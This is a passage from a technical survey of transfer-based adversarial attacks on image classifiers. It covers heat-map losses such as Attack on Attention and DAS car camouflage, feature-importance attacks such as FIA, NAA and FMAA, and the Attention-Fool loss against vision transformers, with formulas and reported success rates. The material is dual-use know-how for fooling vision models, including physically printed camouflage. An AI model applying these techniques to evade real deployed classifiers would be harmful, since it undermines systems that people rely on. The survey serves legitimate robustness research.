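The same kind of term can train a generator, a network that produces the adversarial image in one pass rather than by iterative search. The Attentive-Diversity Attack of 2022, also described in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks*, combines a classification loss with a reward for moving the heat map away from the clean image's. It also feeds the generator random numbers, so that the same photograph can yield several adversarial images that disturb different features. Its success rate averaged 44.1% across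 the 13 models and defences that Wang and colleagues tested, compared with 75.1% for a generator trained to change the surrogate's feature maps without computing a heat map. The two attacks differ in more than their losses, but the comparison provides no evidence that the heat map helped.

### The four losses of Attack on Attention

Chen and colleagues, whose Attack on Attention (AoA) dates from the same year as ATA, tried to do without cross-entropy altogether. They computed SGLRP maps, which isolate the evidence that sets one class apart from the others, and wrote several losses on them. Let $h_y$ be the map for the correct class and $h_s$ the map for the class with the second-highest probability. SGLRP removes negative scores, so the norm $\|h\|_1$ is simply the sum of all the scores in a map. The attacker minimises one of the following:

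$$L_{\text{suppress}} = \|h_y(x')\|_1$$

$$L_{\text{distract}} = -\left\| \frac{h_y(x')}{\max h_y(x')} - \frac{h_y(x)}{\max h_y(x)} \right\|_1$$

$$L_{\text{boundary}} = \|h_y(x')\|_1 - \|h_s(x')\|_1$$

$$L_{\text{log}} = \log \|h_y(x')\|_1 - \log \|h_s(x')\|_1$$

The suppress loss lowers the scores in the correct class's heat map. The distract loss changes where that map's high scores fall. It divides each map by its highest score, so lowering all the scores by the same factor does not help. Like the term in ATA, the distract loss gives the attack no direction to follow at the clean image, where the two maps being compared are identical.

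The boundary loss compares the correct class with a rival class, as a margin loss does, but uses the strength of their maps instead of their logits. It falls when the correct class's map weakens or the rival class's map strengthens. The log-boundary loss compares the same two quantities as a ratio.

Suppose the map for the correct class has a norm of 8 and the rival's a norm of 2. If something in the network scales both maps by the same factor, the losses behave differently:

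| | Norm for correct class | Norm for rival | Boundary loss | Log-boundary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original maps | 8 | 2 | 6 | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Both doubled | 16 | 4 | 12 | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| Both halved | 4 | 1 | 3 | log 4 ≈ 1.39 |

An attacker can therefore halve the boundary loss by scaling down both maps, even though the correct class keeps the same fourfold advantage. This leaves the log-boundary loss unchanged, because it depends only on the ratio between the maps.

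The loophole is serious because SGLRP maps fade when the classifier is confident. If the correct class has probability 0.9 and a rival has 0.05, their starting values, $p(1-p)$, are 0.09 and 0.0475. If the classifier then becomes more confident in the correct answer and the probabilities change to 0.999 and 0.0005, the starting values drop to about 0.0010 and 0.0005. The difference between them shrinks from 0.04 to 0.0005, which would count as great progress under the boundary loss, although the image is now further from being misclassified. The ratio between them barely changes, rising from 1.9 to 2.0.

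The suppress loss has the same flaw. Moving the classifier from a probability of 0.9 to an even split raises the starting value from 0.09 to 0.25, so at first the loss can penalise the change the attacker wants. These starting values are only a rough guide to the strength of the finished maps, which also depends on how the relevance travels back through the layers.

The logarithm also changes the direction of the step. The boundary loss weights the gradients of the two norms equally, while the log-boundary loss divides the gradient of each norm by that norm's value. If the correct class's map has norm 8 and the rival's has norm 2, the weights are 1/8 and 1/2, so strengthening the rival's map counts four times as much as weakening the correct one by the same amount. This difference remains even if the attack rescales the overall loss gradient to a fixed length at every step.

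### Putting cross-entropy back

The final AoA loss adds cross-entropy to the log-boundary loss:

$$L_{\text{AoA}} = L_{\text{log}} - \lambda\, J(x', y), \qquad \lambda = 1000 .$$

The minus sign is there because the attacker minimises $L_{\text{AoA}}$ and wants $J$ to rise.

The effect of a cross-entropy weight of 1,000 depends on the classifier's confidence, because the cross-entropy gradient contains the factor $1 - p_y$. If only one other class has a non-negligible probability, multiplying this factor by 1,000 gives about 0.05 when the correct class leads by 10 logits, about 7 when it leads by 5, and 500 when the two classes are level. The heat-map term can therefore have the larger influence on the attack while the classifier is very confident, with cross-entropy becoming dominant as the image approaches the decision boundary. The exact point where this change happens depends on the size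 of the heat-map gradient, which varies between images and networks.

The algorithm is the standard attack loop with two changes. Instead of taking the sign of the gradient $g$, it divides $g$ by the average absolute value of its entries. And instead of running for a fixed number of steps, it repeats until the root-mean-square change (RMSE) reaches a set limit. With $N$ for the number of pixel values, each step is

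$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left( x_t - \alpha\, \frac{g(x_t)}{\|g(x_t)\|_1 / N} \right).$$

PGD and I-FGSM move every value by the same amount. Here the average movement before clipping is $\alpha$, but pixels with larger gradients move further. The loop also continues after the surrogate first misclassifies the image. This suits a transfer attack, because another network may still correctly classify an image that has only just crossed the surrogate's decision boundary.

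### How the losses compared

Chen and colleagues tested the losses on 1,000 images with ResNet50 as the surrogate, stopping each attack at an RMSE of 7 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. If every value changed by the same amount, each would change by 7/255, less than half the cap of 16/255 common in transfer tests. The two limits are not interchangeable, however, because an RMSE limit lets some values change by much more if others change less.

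They then showed the images to DenseNet121, which the attack had never used:

| Objective | Success rate on DenseNet121 (%) |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (PGD) | 67.8 |
| Boundary loss | 50.2 |
| Log-boundary loss | 74.9 |
| Log-boundary loss plus cross-entropy (AoA) | 78.7 |

The boundary loss did 17.6 points worse than cross-entropy, so targeting a heat map evidently does not guarantee a stronger attack. The log-boundary loss uses the same kind of map, the same two classes and the same surrogate, but taking logarithms added 24.7 points, more than twice AoA's advantage over PGD. The fading loophole would explain such a gap, though other effects of the logarithm, such as the shift of weight towards the rival's map, could also contribute.

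The log-boundary loss beat PGD by 7.1 points without any cross-entropy term, which is the best evidence in this comparison that the heat map contains information useful for transfer. Adding cross-entropy gained another 3.8 points. With 1,000 images, that gain is about two standard errors, assuming the two sets of outcomes are independent, so it is less certain than the total gain of 10.9 points over PGD.

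Some of that total may come from the AoA algorithm's pixel update, which differs from PGD's, rather than from the heat maps. Using the AoA update with a cross-entropy loss would separate the two effects. The figures are also for only one surrogate and one victim, and the advantage varies a good deal with the surrogate.

The best loss in the table combines a heat-map term with cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues started with the heat map and added cross-entropy, the reverse of ATA. One advantage of their mixture over ATA's is that the log-boundary term favours a shift from evidence for the correct class to evidence for its rival, whereas ATA's term rewards any departure from the clean map.

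DAmageNet is a public set of 50,000 adversarial images made from the ImageNet validation set using AoA. All 13 ordinary networks tested on it had error rates above 85%. Developers can use the images to test a network's robustness without running an attack. But the images are fixed, so a network that handles them well could still fail against an attack designed for it. The error rates also reflect the whole attack, so they don't show how much of the damage is due to the heat-map term.

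### Later variants

All of these attacks alter the pixels of a finished image. In *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (DAS), Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) instead designed car paintwork to make classifiers fail on pictures of the car from many angles and distances. DAS renders a 3D model of the car with the current paintwork, computes a heat map of the rendered picture, and changes the paintwork to break up the map.

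DAS first finds the connected regions of the map, meaning groups of adjoining pixels whose scores all exceed a threshold. For $K$ such regions, it minimises

$$L_d = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{G_k}{N - N_k},$$

where $G_k$ is the sum of the scores in region $k$, $N_k$ is its number of pixels and $N$ is the number of pixels in the whole map. As an example, take a map of 100 pixels with a single region of 20, each scoring 0.9. The loss is $18/80 = 0.225$. Splitting that region into two separate ones of 10 pixels each lowers the loss to $9/90 = 0.1$, although the total score has not changed. The attacker can therefore make progress by scattering the map as well as by dimming it.

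The full objective has two further terms but no classification loss. One keeps the paintwork close to a chosen picture, such as a smiling face, so that people take it for ordinary decoration. This term weights changes along the picture's edges nine times as heavily as changes elsewhere, because people rely on shapes to recognise things. The other smooths out differences between neighbouring pixels.

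In a driving simulator, Wang, Liu and colleagues optimised the paintwork with heat maps from ResNet-50, then tested it on four other classifiers, using 3,000 new pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. MeshAdv is an earlier attack on 3D objects, which they also ran with ResNet-50.

| Paintwork | Inception-v3 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
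| Original car | 74.4 | 40.6 | 73.5 | 71.9 |
| Picture and smoothing terms, no heat map | 59.9 | 50.0 | 47.9 | 75.1 |
| MeshAdv | 42.3 | 32.4 | 35.3 | 58.0 |
| Full DAS objective | 39.9 | 30.2 | 32.5 | 55.4 |
| Heat-map and smoothing terms, no picture term | 36.5 | 25.9 | 31.2 | 51.7 |

In the second row, the paintwork was optimised only to resemble the picture, not to fool a classifier. This alone lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by nearly 26 points, well over half of the 41 points it lost under the full objective. The same paintwork raised accuracy on VGG-19 and DenseNet, so the heat-map loss was responsible for the whole drop on those models, to 30.2% and 55.4%. A heat-map loss can evidently produce transferable errors without a classification term, at least when the attacker may repaint the object instead of making tiny changes to its pixels.

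It is harder to tell whether it does so better than a classification loss. DAS beat MeshAdv by two to three points on each network, but the methods differ in more than their losses, and Wang, Liu and colleagues did not run their pipeline with cross-entropy in place of $L_d$.

They also printed the designs, stuck them on a toy car and took 144 photographs. DAS reduced accuracy from 58.3% to 31.9% on Inception-v3 and from 46.5% to 34.0% on DenseNet. It reduced accuracy the most of the four attacks on every network, but on VGG-19 and ResNet-152 it caused only two more photographs to be misclassified than the next best attack.

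In a test with 106 participants, the DAS camouflage scored highest for naturalness, at 60.4%, followed by MeshAdv at 43.4%. The picture term makes the camouflage look more natural but reduces attack strength by between one and five points, as the last two rows of the table show.

A more recent attack, *ALDA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses the heat map to guide the search for the perturbation. Some attacks randomly transform the image at each step to avoid overfitting the surrogate, but these transformations don't account for which regions matter to the network. To address this, ALDA finds those regions with Grad-CAM and uses them in a look-ahead mechanism, which corrects the image during the search, and in data augmentation that deliberately disrupts them.

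On ImageNet, Guo and colleagues report success rates about 3.6% higher on average than those of earlier leading transfer attacks, including against adversarially trained models. Their attack uses Grad-CAM to guide the search and the augmentation, so this result is not evidence for putting the map in the loss.

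## Losses on internal features weighted by importance

Grad-CAM builds its heat map from the feature maps of a hidden layer. An attacker can change those features directly, without using the heat map. Here a feature is one cell of one feature map, and $\phi_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$ for the image $x$.

### Distorting a whole layer

The simplest feature attack rewards any change. NRDM, short for neural representation distortion method, dates from 2018 and maximises the distance between the features of the altered image and those of the clean one:

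$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 .$$

Like the heat-map term in ATA, this distance gives the attack no direction at the clean image, and it rewards a rise in a feature as much as an equal fall.

The feature disruptive attack (FDA) of 2019 picks a direction for each feature. At every position of the layer's grid, the attacker averages the clean activations across the channels. FDA treats features above this average as support for the correct class and features below it as evidence against. The attacker then maximises

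$$\log \|\phi_{\text{low}}(x')\|_2 - \log \|\phi_{\text{high}}(x')\|_2 ,$$

which raises the weakly active features and lowers the strongly active ones.

However, a strongly active feature can lower the correct class's logit, and a weak one can raise it. Suppose one position has three features with a mean activation of 4, and the logit depends on them linearly:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Change in correct logit |
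|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean activation | 6 | 5 | 1 | |
| Gradient of the correct logit | 1 | −2 | 3 | |
| Change that FDA rewards | −1 | −1 | +1 | +4 |
| Change that follows the gradient | −1 | +1 | −1 | −6 |

NRDM scores both changes the same because each moves every feature by 1. FDA favours the one that makes the classifier more confident in the correct answer. This is a deliberately bad case for FDA, but it shows that the loss has no information about how the later layers use a feature.

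Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, give another explanation for why such attacks transfer poorly. Classifiers learn any pattern that improves accuracy, including patterns that look like noise to people, and different networks learn different patterns. An attack that distorts all features alike therefore wastes part of its perturbation budget on patterns that the victim model does not use.

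### How FIA chooses its weights

Their feature importance-aware attack (FIA) gives each feature a weight before the attack begins and then keeps the weights fixed. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the clean image and set random pixels to zero in each. The probability of dropping a pixel is 0.3, or 0.1 if the victim is an adversarially trained model.
2. Run each copy through the surrogate and backpropagate from the correct class's logit to a chosen middle layer. This gives one gradient per feature for each copy.
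3. Add up the 30 gradients of each feature, then divide all the sums by their joint $L_2$ norm.
4. Run ten steps of MI-FGSM to lower the weighted sum of the altered image's features.

With $M_n$ for the $n$-th random mask, $\odot$ for multiplication pixel by pixel and $C$ for the norm in step 3, the weights and the loss are

$$w_i = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{n=1}^{30} \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial \phi_i}(x \odot M_n), \qquad L_{\text{FIA}}(x') = \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x') .$$

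Lowering this loss reduces features with positive weights and increases those with negative weights.

The masks are meant to separate the object's features from noise specific to the surrogate. An object usually stays recognisable with 30% of its pixels missing, so its features should get similar gradients in every copy. Gradients from model-specific noise should change with the mask and partly cancel out when averaged. If these fluctuations were independent between copies, averaging over 30 copies would shrink their typical size by a factor of about 5.5, the square root of 30. SmoothGrad relies on the same kind of averaging.

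Because the weights are fixed, the attack needs no second derivatives, and the only extra work is the 30 passes at the start. If a forward and a backward pass take equal computation, the whole attack takes 2.5 to 3 times as much computation as ten steps of MI-FGSM. The ratio stays below 4 because the loop can skip every layer above the chosen one, and the initial passes can skip the backward computation below it.

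FIA's weighted sum closely resembles a Grad-CAM map, except that FIA has a separate weight for every cell and keeps both signs.

### The loss as a linearised logit

The signs tie the loss to the logit, as they do for signed heat maps. Suppose the attacker skips the masks and uses the raw gradients at the clean image, $w_i^{\text{raw}} = \partial z_y / \partial \phi_i\,(x)$. The layers above the chosen one compute the logit from the features, so to first order

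$$z_y(x') \approx z_y(x) + \sum_i w_i^{\text{raw}} \big(\phi_i(x') - \phi_i(x)\big) .$$

Only $\phi_i(x')$ changes during the attack, so minimising the raw-weighted sum of features is the same as minimising this linear approximation of the correct class's logit.

At the first step, the two losses even have exactly the same gradient. By the chain rule, the gradients with respect to the pixels are

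$$\nabla L_{\text{raw}}(x') = \sum_i \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial \phi_i}(x)\, \nabla \phi_i(x'), \qquad \nabla z_y(x') = \sum_i \frac{\partial z_y}{\partial \phi_i}(x')\, \nabla \phi_i(x') .$$

The gradients of the feature loss and the logit differ only because the attacker evaluates the upper layers' gradient at the clean image for the feature loss and at the current image for the logit. In a ReLU network, the two match until a unit above the chosen layer switches on or off.

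With raw weights, the feature loss is a logit attack that keeps using the upper layers' gradients from the original image, which become less accurate as the image changes. FIA adds averaging over 30 masked copies of the image. The averaged weights describe how the mean logit of these copies would change if the attacker shifted the features of every copy by the same amount.

An ablation by Wang, Guo and colleagues supports this reading. They compared three losses on the same layers:

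$$\sum_i |\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x')|, \qquad \sum_i w_i^{\text{raw}} \big(\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x')\big), \qquad \sum_i w_i \big(\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x')\big) .$$

The attacker maximises each of the three losses. The unweighted loss resembles NRDM, and the loss with averaged weights $w_i$ is equivalent to FIA's. The loss with averaged weights beat the other two by a large margin in every test, so weighting hidden-layer features by gradients is not enough without averaging.

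The ablation doesn't show whether the averaging has to happen at a hidden layer, because it doesn't include a run that lowers the logit or raises cross-entropy using gradients averaged over the same masked copies at every step. Many attacks that keep cross-entropy as their loss also average gradients over altered copies of the image.

The effects of the settings fit the idea that averaging removes noise. Increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 raised the success rate, with diminishing returns. Dropping half the pixels lowered it considerably, presumably because too little of the object was left to give consistent gradients.

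### FIA's results from Inception-v3

Wang, Guo and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255. The table shows success rates in per cent for adversarial images made on Inception-v3. PIM spreads each update over a patch of pixels, and PIDIM also resizes and pads the image at random before computing each gradient. Both keep the cross-entropy loss.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 |
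|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41.6 | 38.8 | 29.7 | 38.6 |
| PIM | 55.8 | 51.5 | 46.3 | 61.6 |
| PIDIM | 70.5 | 66.4 | 56.3 | 57.7 |
| NRDM | 60.3 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 38.5 |
| FDA | 42.4 | 36.4 | 25.5 | 31.5 |
| FIA | 83.5 | 80.6 | 64.9 | 71.4 |
| FIA with PIDIM | 87.8 | 85.7 | 74.4 | 82.4 |

FIA roughly doubles the success rate of MI-FGSM on all four networks. NRDM gains almost 19 points over MI-FGSM on Inception-v4, a close relative of the surrogate, but nothing on VGG-16. Distorting a layer's features without weighting them by importance apparently damages features that the two Inception networks share but VGG-16 does not use. FIA improves on NRDM by 23 points on Inception-v4 and by 33 on VGG-16.

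This comparison may have put FDA at a disadvantage, because FDA originally disrupted every layer of the network, but Wang, Guo and colleagues applied all the feature attacks to the same single layer.

MI-FGSM is also a weak baseline for FIA, because it computes each gradient from a single version of the image. FIA's lead shrinks to between 9 and 14 points against the better of PIM and PIDIM on each network. This comparison is a fairer measure of what the feature loss adds, though neither attack uses FIA's masks.

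Results are more mixed for adversarially trained models. FIA fooled an adversarially trained Inception-v3 54.5% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the strongest combination of input transformations with cross-entropy. On an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained against adversarial images from several networks, the same combination did better than FIA, at 31.4% to 23.5%. Using FIA and the transformations together raised the rates to 64.8% and 50.9%, so the two approaches evidently strengthen the attack in different ways.

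FIA's advantage over MI-FGSM also depends on the surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 80.3% of the time and FIA 95.7%. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which uses ResNet-50, FIA's average was almost the same as MI-FGSM's.

### Averaging over other copies

If averaging over copies of the image is what helps, the choice of copies should matter. Several of FIA's successors change little besides that choice. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the neuron attribution-based attack (NAA) in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*. They objected that the gradients in FIA can saturate and so miss an essential feature, just as input gradients can miss an essential pixel. The objection applies most clearly to raw gradients at the original image, which FIA does not use.

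Their remedy extends integrated gradients to a hidden layer. Let $x_s = \bar{x} + s\,(x - \bar{x})$ be a point on the straight line from a black image $\bar{x}$ to the actual image. The attribution of feature $j$ is

$$A_j = \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial \phi_j}(x_s)\, \frac{\partial \phi_j}{\partial x_i}(x_s)\, ds .$$

One derivative measures how the output $F$ responds to the feature, and the other measures how the feature responds to each pixel. Like integrated gradients, the method has the completeness property.

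An exact calculation needs a separate gradient for every feature, nearly a million at each point on the line. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the two factors are uncorrelated along the line. The average of their product then equals the product of their averages:

$$A_j \approx \big(\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(\bar{x})\big) \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial \phi_j}(x_m) .$$

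Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are evenly spaced points on the line, and $n$ is 30.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the output's sensitivity to a feature is uncorrelated with the feature's rate of growth, because they take the lower and upper parts of a network to be independent. This is doubtful, because both factors depend on the same position along the line, and saturation can correlate them. Suppose the sensitivity is 2 at one point and 0 at another, while the rate of growth is 1 at the first point and 3 at the second. The average product is 1, but the product of the averages is 2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ignoring the correlation may even help transfer by making the weights less specific to the surrogate, but they have only indirect evidence for this.

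With this approximation, NAA in its standard form is FIA with 30 darkened copies of the image in place of 30 masked ones. The black image's features are constant, so they don't affect the attack's gradient, and the loss reduces to $\sum_j w_j\, \phi_j(x')$, where $w_j$ is the gradient averaged over 30 points on the line. These points are darkened copies of the image because the baseline is black.

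In a ReLU network without biases, darkening the image multiplies all the features by the same factor and leaves the gradient of the logit with respect to each feature unchanged. The 30 gradients that NAA averages would then be identical, and if $F$ is the logit, NAA would reduce to the linearised logit with raw weights. The averaging has an effect only because real networks have biases.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether to emphasise some attributions over others. They varied the balance between positive and negative attributions and applied functions such as squares and logarithms to favour large or small ones. The plain weighted sum, with equal balance and no transformation, worked best.

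From Inception-v3, NAA beat FIA by 2 to 6 points on ordinary networks and by 8 to 14 points on adversarially trained ones:

| Victim model | MI-FGSM | FIA | NAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 41.1 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 39.9 | 79.1 | 82.4 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 32.7 | 71.6 | 77.1 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 22.9 | 53.3 | 61.5 |
| Inception-v3, trained against three networks | 16.0 | 36.1 | 50.5 |

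Part of NAA's lead in the last row may come from how well each attack was tuned. Wang, Guo and colleagues reached 43.9% with FIA on that kind of model in their own experiments, which used a different set of images. That result would cut NAA's lead from 14 points to less than 7.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *DANAA*, replaced the straight line with a path that follows an attack. Starting from the clean image, each point on the path comes from the previous one:

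$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x F(x_t)) + \text{noise}\big) .$$

The attacker adds up the gradients at the chosen layer along this path and uses the totals as weights. Jin and colleagues present the path as a way to find points that matter for the attack, but in their experiments the step size $\eta$ is 0.0025 and the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise is 0.25. If both use the same pixel scale, as the formula implies, the noise is typically about a hundred times larger than the step. The weights are then closer to an average gradient over noisy copies of the image, as in SmoothGrad, than to an integral along an attack path. Jin and colleagues report an average gain of 7.1% over NAA on adversarially trained models.

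The random patch attack (RPA) of 2022 stays closer to FIA. Wang and colleagues mask whole patches of various sizes instead of single pixels, then average the gradients as FIA does. Masking scattered pixels mostly damages fine texture, while a patch can hide an entire part of the object, such as an ear or a wheel. A feature therefore gets a large weight only if it stays important when other parts of the object are missing. The multi-feature attention attack (MFAA) of 2025 also combines layers, building its weights by aggregating gradients from deeper layers to shallower ones.

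In the 2026 benchmark, RPA and DANAA did much better than FIA, while NAA did only slightly better. This is consistent with noisy or masked copies giving more useful averages than darkened ones, but the attacks also differ in other settings.

### Updating the weights during the attack

FIA computes its weights on the clean image, but the features change at every step. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, recompute the weights each time and blend them with the earlier ones. Their attack, FMAA, uses the update

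$$w_{t+1} = \lambda\, w_t + \frac{G_t}{\|G_t\|_1},$$

where $G_t$ is the average gradient over 30 masked copies of the current image. It has the same form as the momentum in MI-FGSM, but it accumulates gradients at the hidden layer instead of at the pixels. FMAA uses both kinds of momentum.

He et al. define $G_t$ using the training loss, such as cross-entropy, and then minimise the weighted sum of features. With those signs, the attack would lower the classifier's loss and make the correct class more likely. The procedure works as intended if $G_t$ is instead the gradient of the correct class's logit, as in FIA.

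Without masks and with $\lambda = 0$, the weights would be the exact current gradient of the upper layers, and FMAA would be an ordinary iterative attack on the logit. Adding the masks while keeping $\lambda = 0$ averages the gradient over masked copies but uses nothing from previous steps. He and colleagues found that the success rate rose as $\lambda$ increased from 0, peaked between about 1 and 1.5, and then fell. Evidently, the attack transferred better when the weights included earlier gradients than when they stayed close to the surrogate's latest one.

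FMAA sets $\lambda = 1.1$. Because this is greater than 1, the influence of old gradients grows with each step. By the tenth step, the gradient from the clean image counts $1.1^9 \approx 2.4$ times as much as the newest one. FMAA therefore serves more to average gradients over the steps of the attack, in addition to averaging over masks, than to keep the weights up to date.

The first step also uses heavier masking, with a drop probability of 0.4 instead of 0.1. In total, the attack computes 300 gradients for its weights, ten times as many as FIA.

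Averaged over nine ordinary networks, including the surrogate where it was one of them, FMAA's success rates and its gains over FIA were:

| Surrogate | FMAA (%) | Gain over FIA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 86.2 | 9.1 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 85.7 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.7 | 4.2 |
| VGG-16 | 97.7 | 1.7 |

The gain on VGG-16 was small partly because FIA already succeeded 96% of the time, leaving little room for improvement. For Inception-v3, He and colleagues attacked an earlier layer than FIA's original experiments did, so the change of layer may have contributed to the gain. For Inception-ResNet-v2, both used the same layer, and FMAA still gained 10 points.

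*Transferable Dual-Domain Feature Importance Attack against AI-Generated Image Detector* (2025) studies attacks on classifiers that separate real images from generated ones. It points out that updating the importance weights is risky because they depend more and more on the surrogate as the attack proceeds. This dependence would explain why FMAA does best when the early gradients keep most of their influence.

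*Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the black-box feature attack (BFA), which also takes gradients from altered images, but does so to suppress features specific to the surrogate and give more weight to those that other networks are likely to share. According to the 2026 benchmark, the attacker first runs an ordinary iterative attack and computes the weights from its intermediate images. An ordinary attack quickly disables the features the surrogate relies on most, so gradients at these images may show which other features still support the correct class.

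BFA also changes FIA's loss to treat positive and negative factors separately. BFA ranked first among the attacks that change the loss in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, and they credit this separation for the result. Their explanation seems to conflict with the NAA experiments, in which treating the two kinds of factors equally worked best. However, BFA and NAA start from different weights, and a ranking of complete attacks can't show which of BFA's changes put it first.

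### Taking several steps in feature space

FIA's loss is linear in the features, so its gradient with respect to feature $i$ is always $w_i$. The target direction in feature space is therefore the same at all ten steps of the attack, however far the features have already moved. Only the features' gradient with respect to the pixels changes from step to step.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* that the main weakness of existing feature attacks is that they amount to a single step along the direction of feature importance, despite taking many steps in pixel space. This description fits FIA and the standard form of NAA exactly, but it fits FMAA less well because FMAA's weights change during the attack.

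P2FA changes the features before the pixels. The attacker moves the features several times, guided by their importance, and then searches for pixels that produce the new features. Repeating the move can help only if its direction changes, because repeated moves in one direction amount to a single longer move. The direction can change because the upper layers respond differently once the features have moved.

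The inversion is generally only approximate, because most combinations of features do not correspond to any image within the perturbation budget. FIA avoids this problem by adjusting the pixels from the start, but its direction is fixed.

*Improving the transferability of adversarial attacks via self-ensemble* (2024) instead varies the attack's starting point. Its method, SEFA, begins with several mutually orthogonal perturbations, which spread the search over different directions and make it less likely to end in a poor local optimum. The reported gains over earlier transfer attacks are 7.7% on undefended models and 13.4% on defended ones.

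Liu and colleagues report that P2FA transfers better than the leading attacks they compared it with. In the 2026 benchmark, it ranked second to BFA among the attacks that change the loss.

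## Losses on the attention weights of vision transformers

An attacker can also target a vision transformer's attention weights, which set how much each token draws on every other token. If the other tokens draw heavily on one altered patch, its influence spreads over the whole image. The cross-entropy gradient already passes through these weights, so a separate loss on them is useful only if it leads to attacks that cross-entropy alone would not.

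### Two paths through an attention head

An attention head computes the output for token $i$ as a weighted sum of value vectors, $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. By the product rule, a small change in the input changes this output in two ways:

$$do_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, dv_j + \sum_j da_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The first sum is the value path, where the content that tokens pass on changes but the proportions do not. The second is the attention path, where only the proportions change.

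Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, measured the size of the attention path relative to the value path, taking the median over tokens and heads. The ratio was typically about one twentieth in the first six layers of several ViT and DeiT models. (DeiT shares the original ViT's basic architecture but is trained differently.) They concluded that a cross-entropy attack treats the attention weights as nearly constant and works mainly through the values.

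The ratio is higher near the output. In the last of the twelve layers, its average over 100 images was between 0.10 and 0.47, depending on the model. A median can also be low even if the attention path is large in a minority of heads.

The softmax helps to explain the small gradient. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that the softmax turns into $a_{ij}$, then

$$\frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}(1 - a_{ij}),$$

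which is close to zero when the weight is near 0 or near 1. Suppose a token gives the attacker's patch a weight of 0.0001. Judging by the gradient, raising the patch's score by 10 would add only 0.001 to that weight. In fact the weight would rise to 0.69, because the softmax is exponential. A gradient attack can therefore overlook a change that would capture most of the token's attention.

### What makes attention easy to redirect

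To exploit this, an attacker must move the scores far enough. Lovisotto and colleagues studied how hard that is in an artificial attention head. Its tokens are random vectors whose $d$ entries each have mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The query of token $x$ is $-wx$ and its key is $wx$. The attacker may change a single token, by at most $\epsilon$ per entry, and succeeds if at least 95% of the queries give that token a weight of 0.99 or more.

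The attack needed a smaller $\epsilon$ when the weight scale $w$, the dimension $d$ or the size of the mean $\mu$ was larger. A short calculation shows why. If $\mu$ is positive and the attacker lowers every entry of the token by $\epsilon$, its score with the query of token $x_j$ rises by

$$\frac{w^2 \epsilon}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_i x_{ji} \approx w^2 \epsilon\, \mu \sqrt{d} .$$

With $w = \mu = \epsilon = 1$ and $d = 64$, the average rise is 8, and doubling $w$ increases it to 32. With $\mu = 0$, the average rise is zero, since the score goes up for about half of the queries and down for the others. A large mean puts the queries in one cluster and the keys in another, far away, so a key that moves towards the query cluster gets closer to all the queries at once.

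Trained transformers tend to have all three properties. Their queries and keys have many dimensions, and the normalisation layers before each attention block usually add learned offsets, so the inputs are not centred on zero. Lovisotto and colleagues also computed the largest singular value of the product of the query and key matrices, the most this product can stretch a vector. In the first layer it was 0.8 before training, compared with 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in a trained DeiT-B. In the sixth layer the trained values were 4.8 and 29.

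### The Attention-Fool loss

Lovisotto and colleagues designed Attention-Fool as a white-box attack. The attacker replaces one visible square of the image, the size of one transformer patch, and may give its pixels any values. Let $p$ be the token of that square. For head $h$ in layer $l$, with $n$ tokens, the attacker maximises the patch's average score before the softmax:

$$L_{hl} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{q_j \cdot k_p}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

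The derivative of this loss with respect to each score is $1/n$, however small the attention weight is. A second version uses only the query of the class token, an extra token that aggregates information for the classification.

To combine the heads and layers, Attention-Fool takes a smooth maximum, first over heads and then over layers, which amounts to

$$L = \log \sum_{l,h} e^{L_{hl}} .$$

The gradient weights each head in proportion to $e^{L_{hl}}$, so heads where the patch already scores well count more. Lovisotto and colleagues chose this over a plain average because fooling a few heads completely may do more damage than shifting all of them slightly.

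Before computing the scores, they divide each head's queries and keys by their average length. The loss over all queries reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 0.1% with this step, but only to 81.6% without it. Accuracy was 85.0% without any attack and 3.1% under cross-entropy alone. They attribute the attack's failure without this step to heads whose scores are on different scales.

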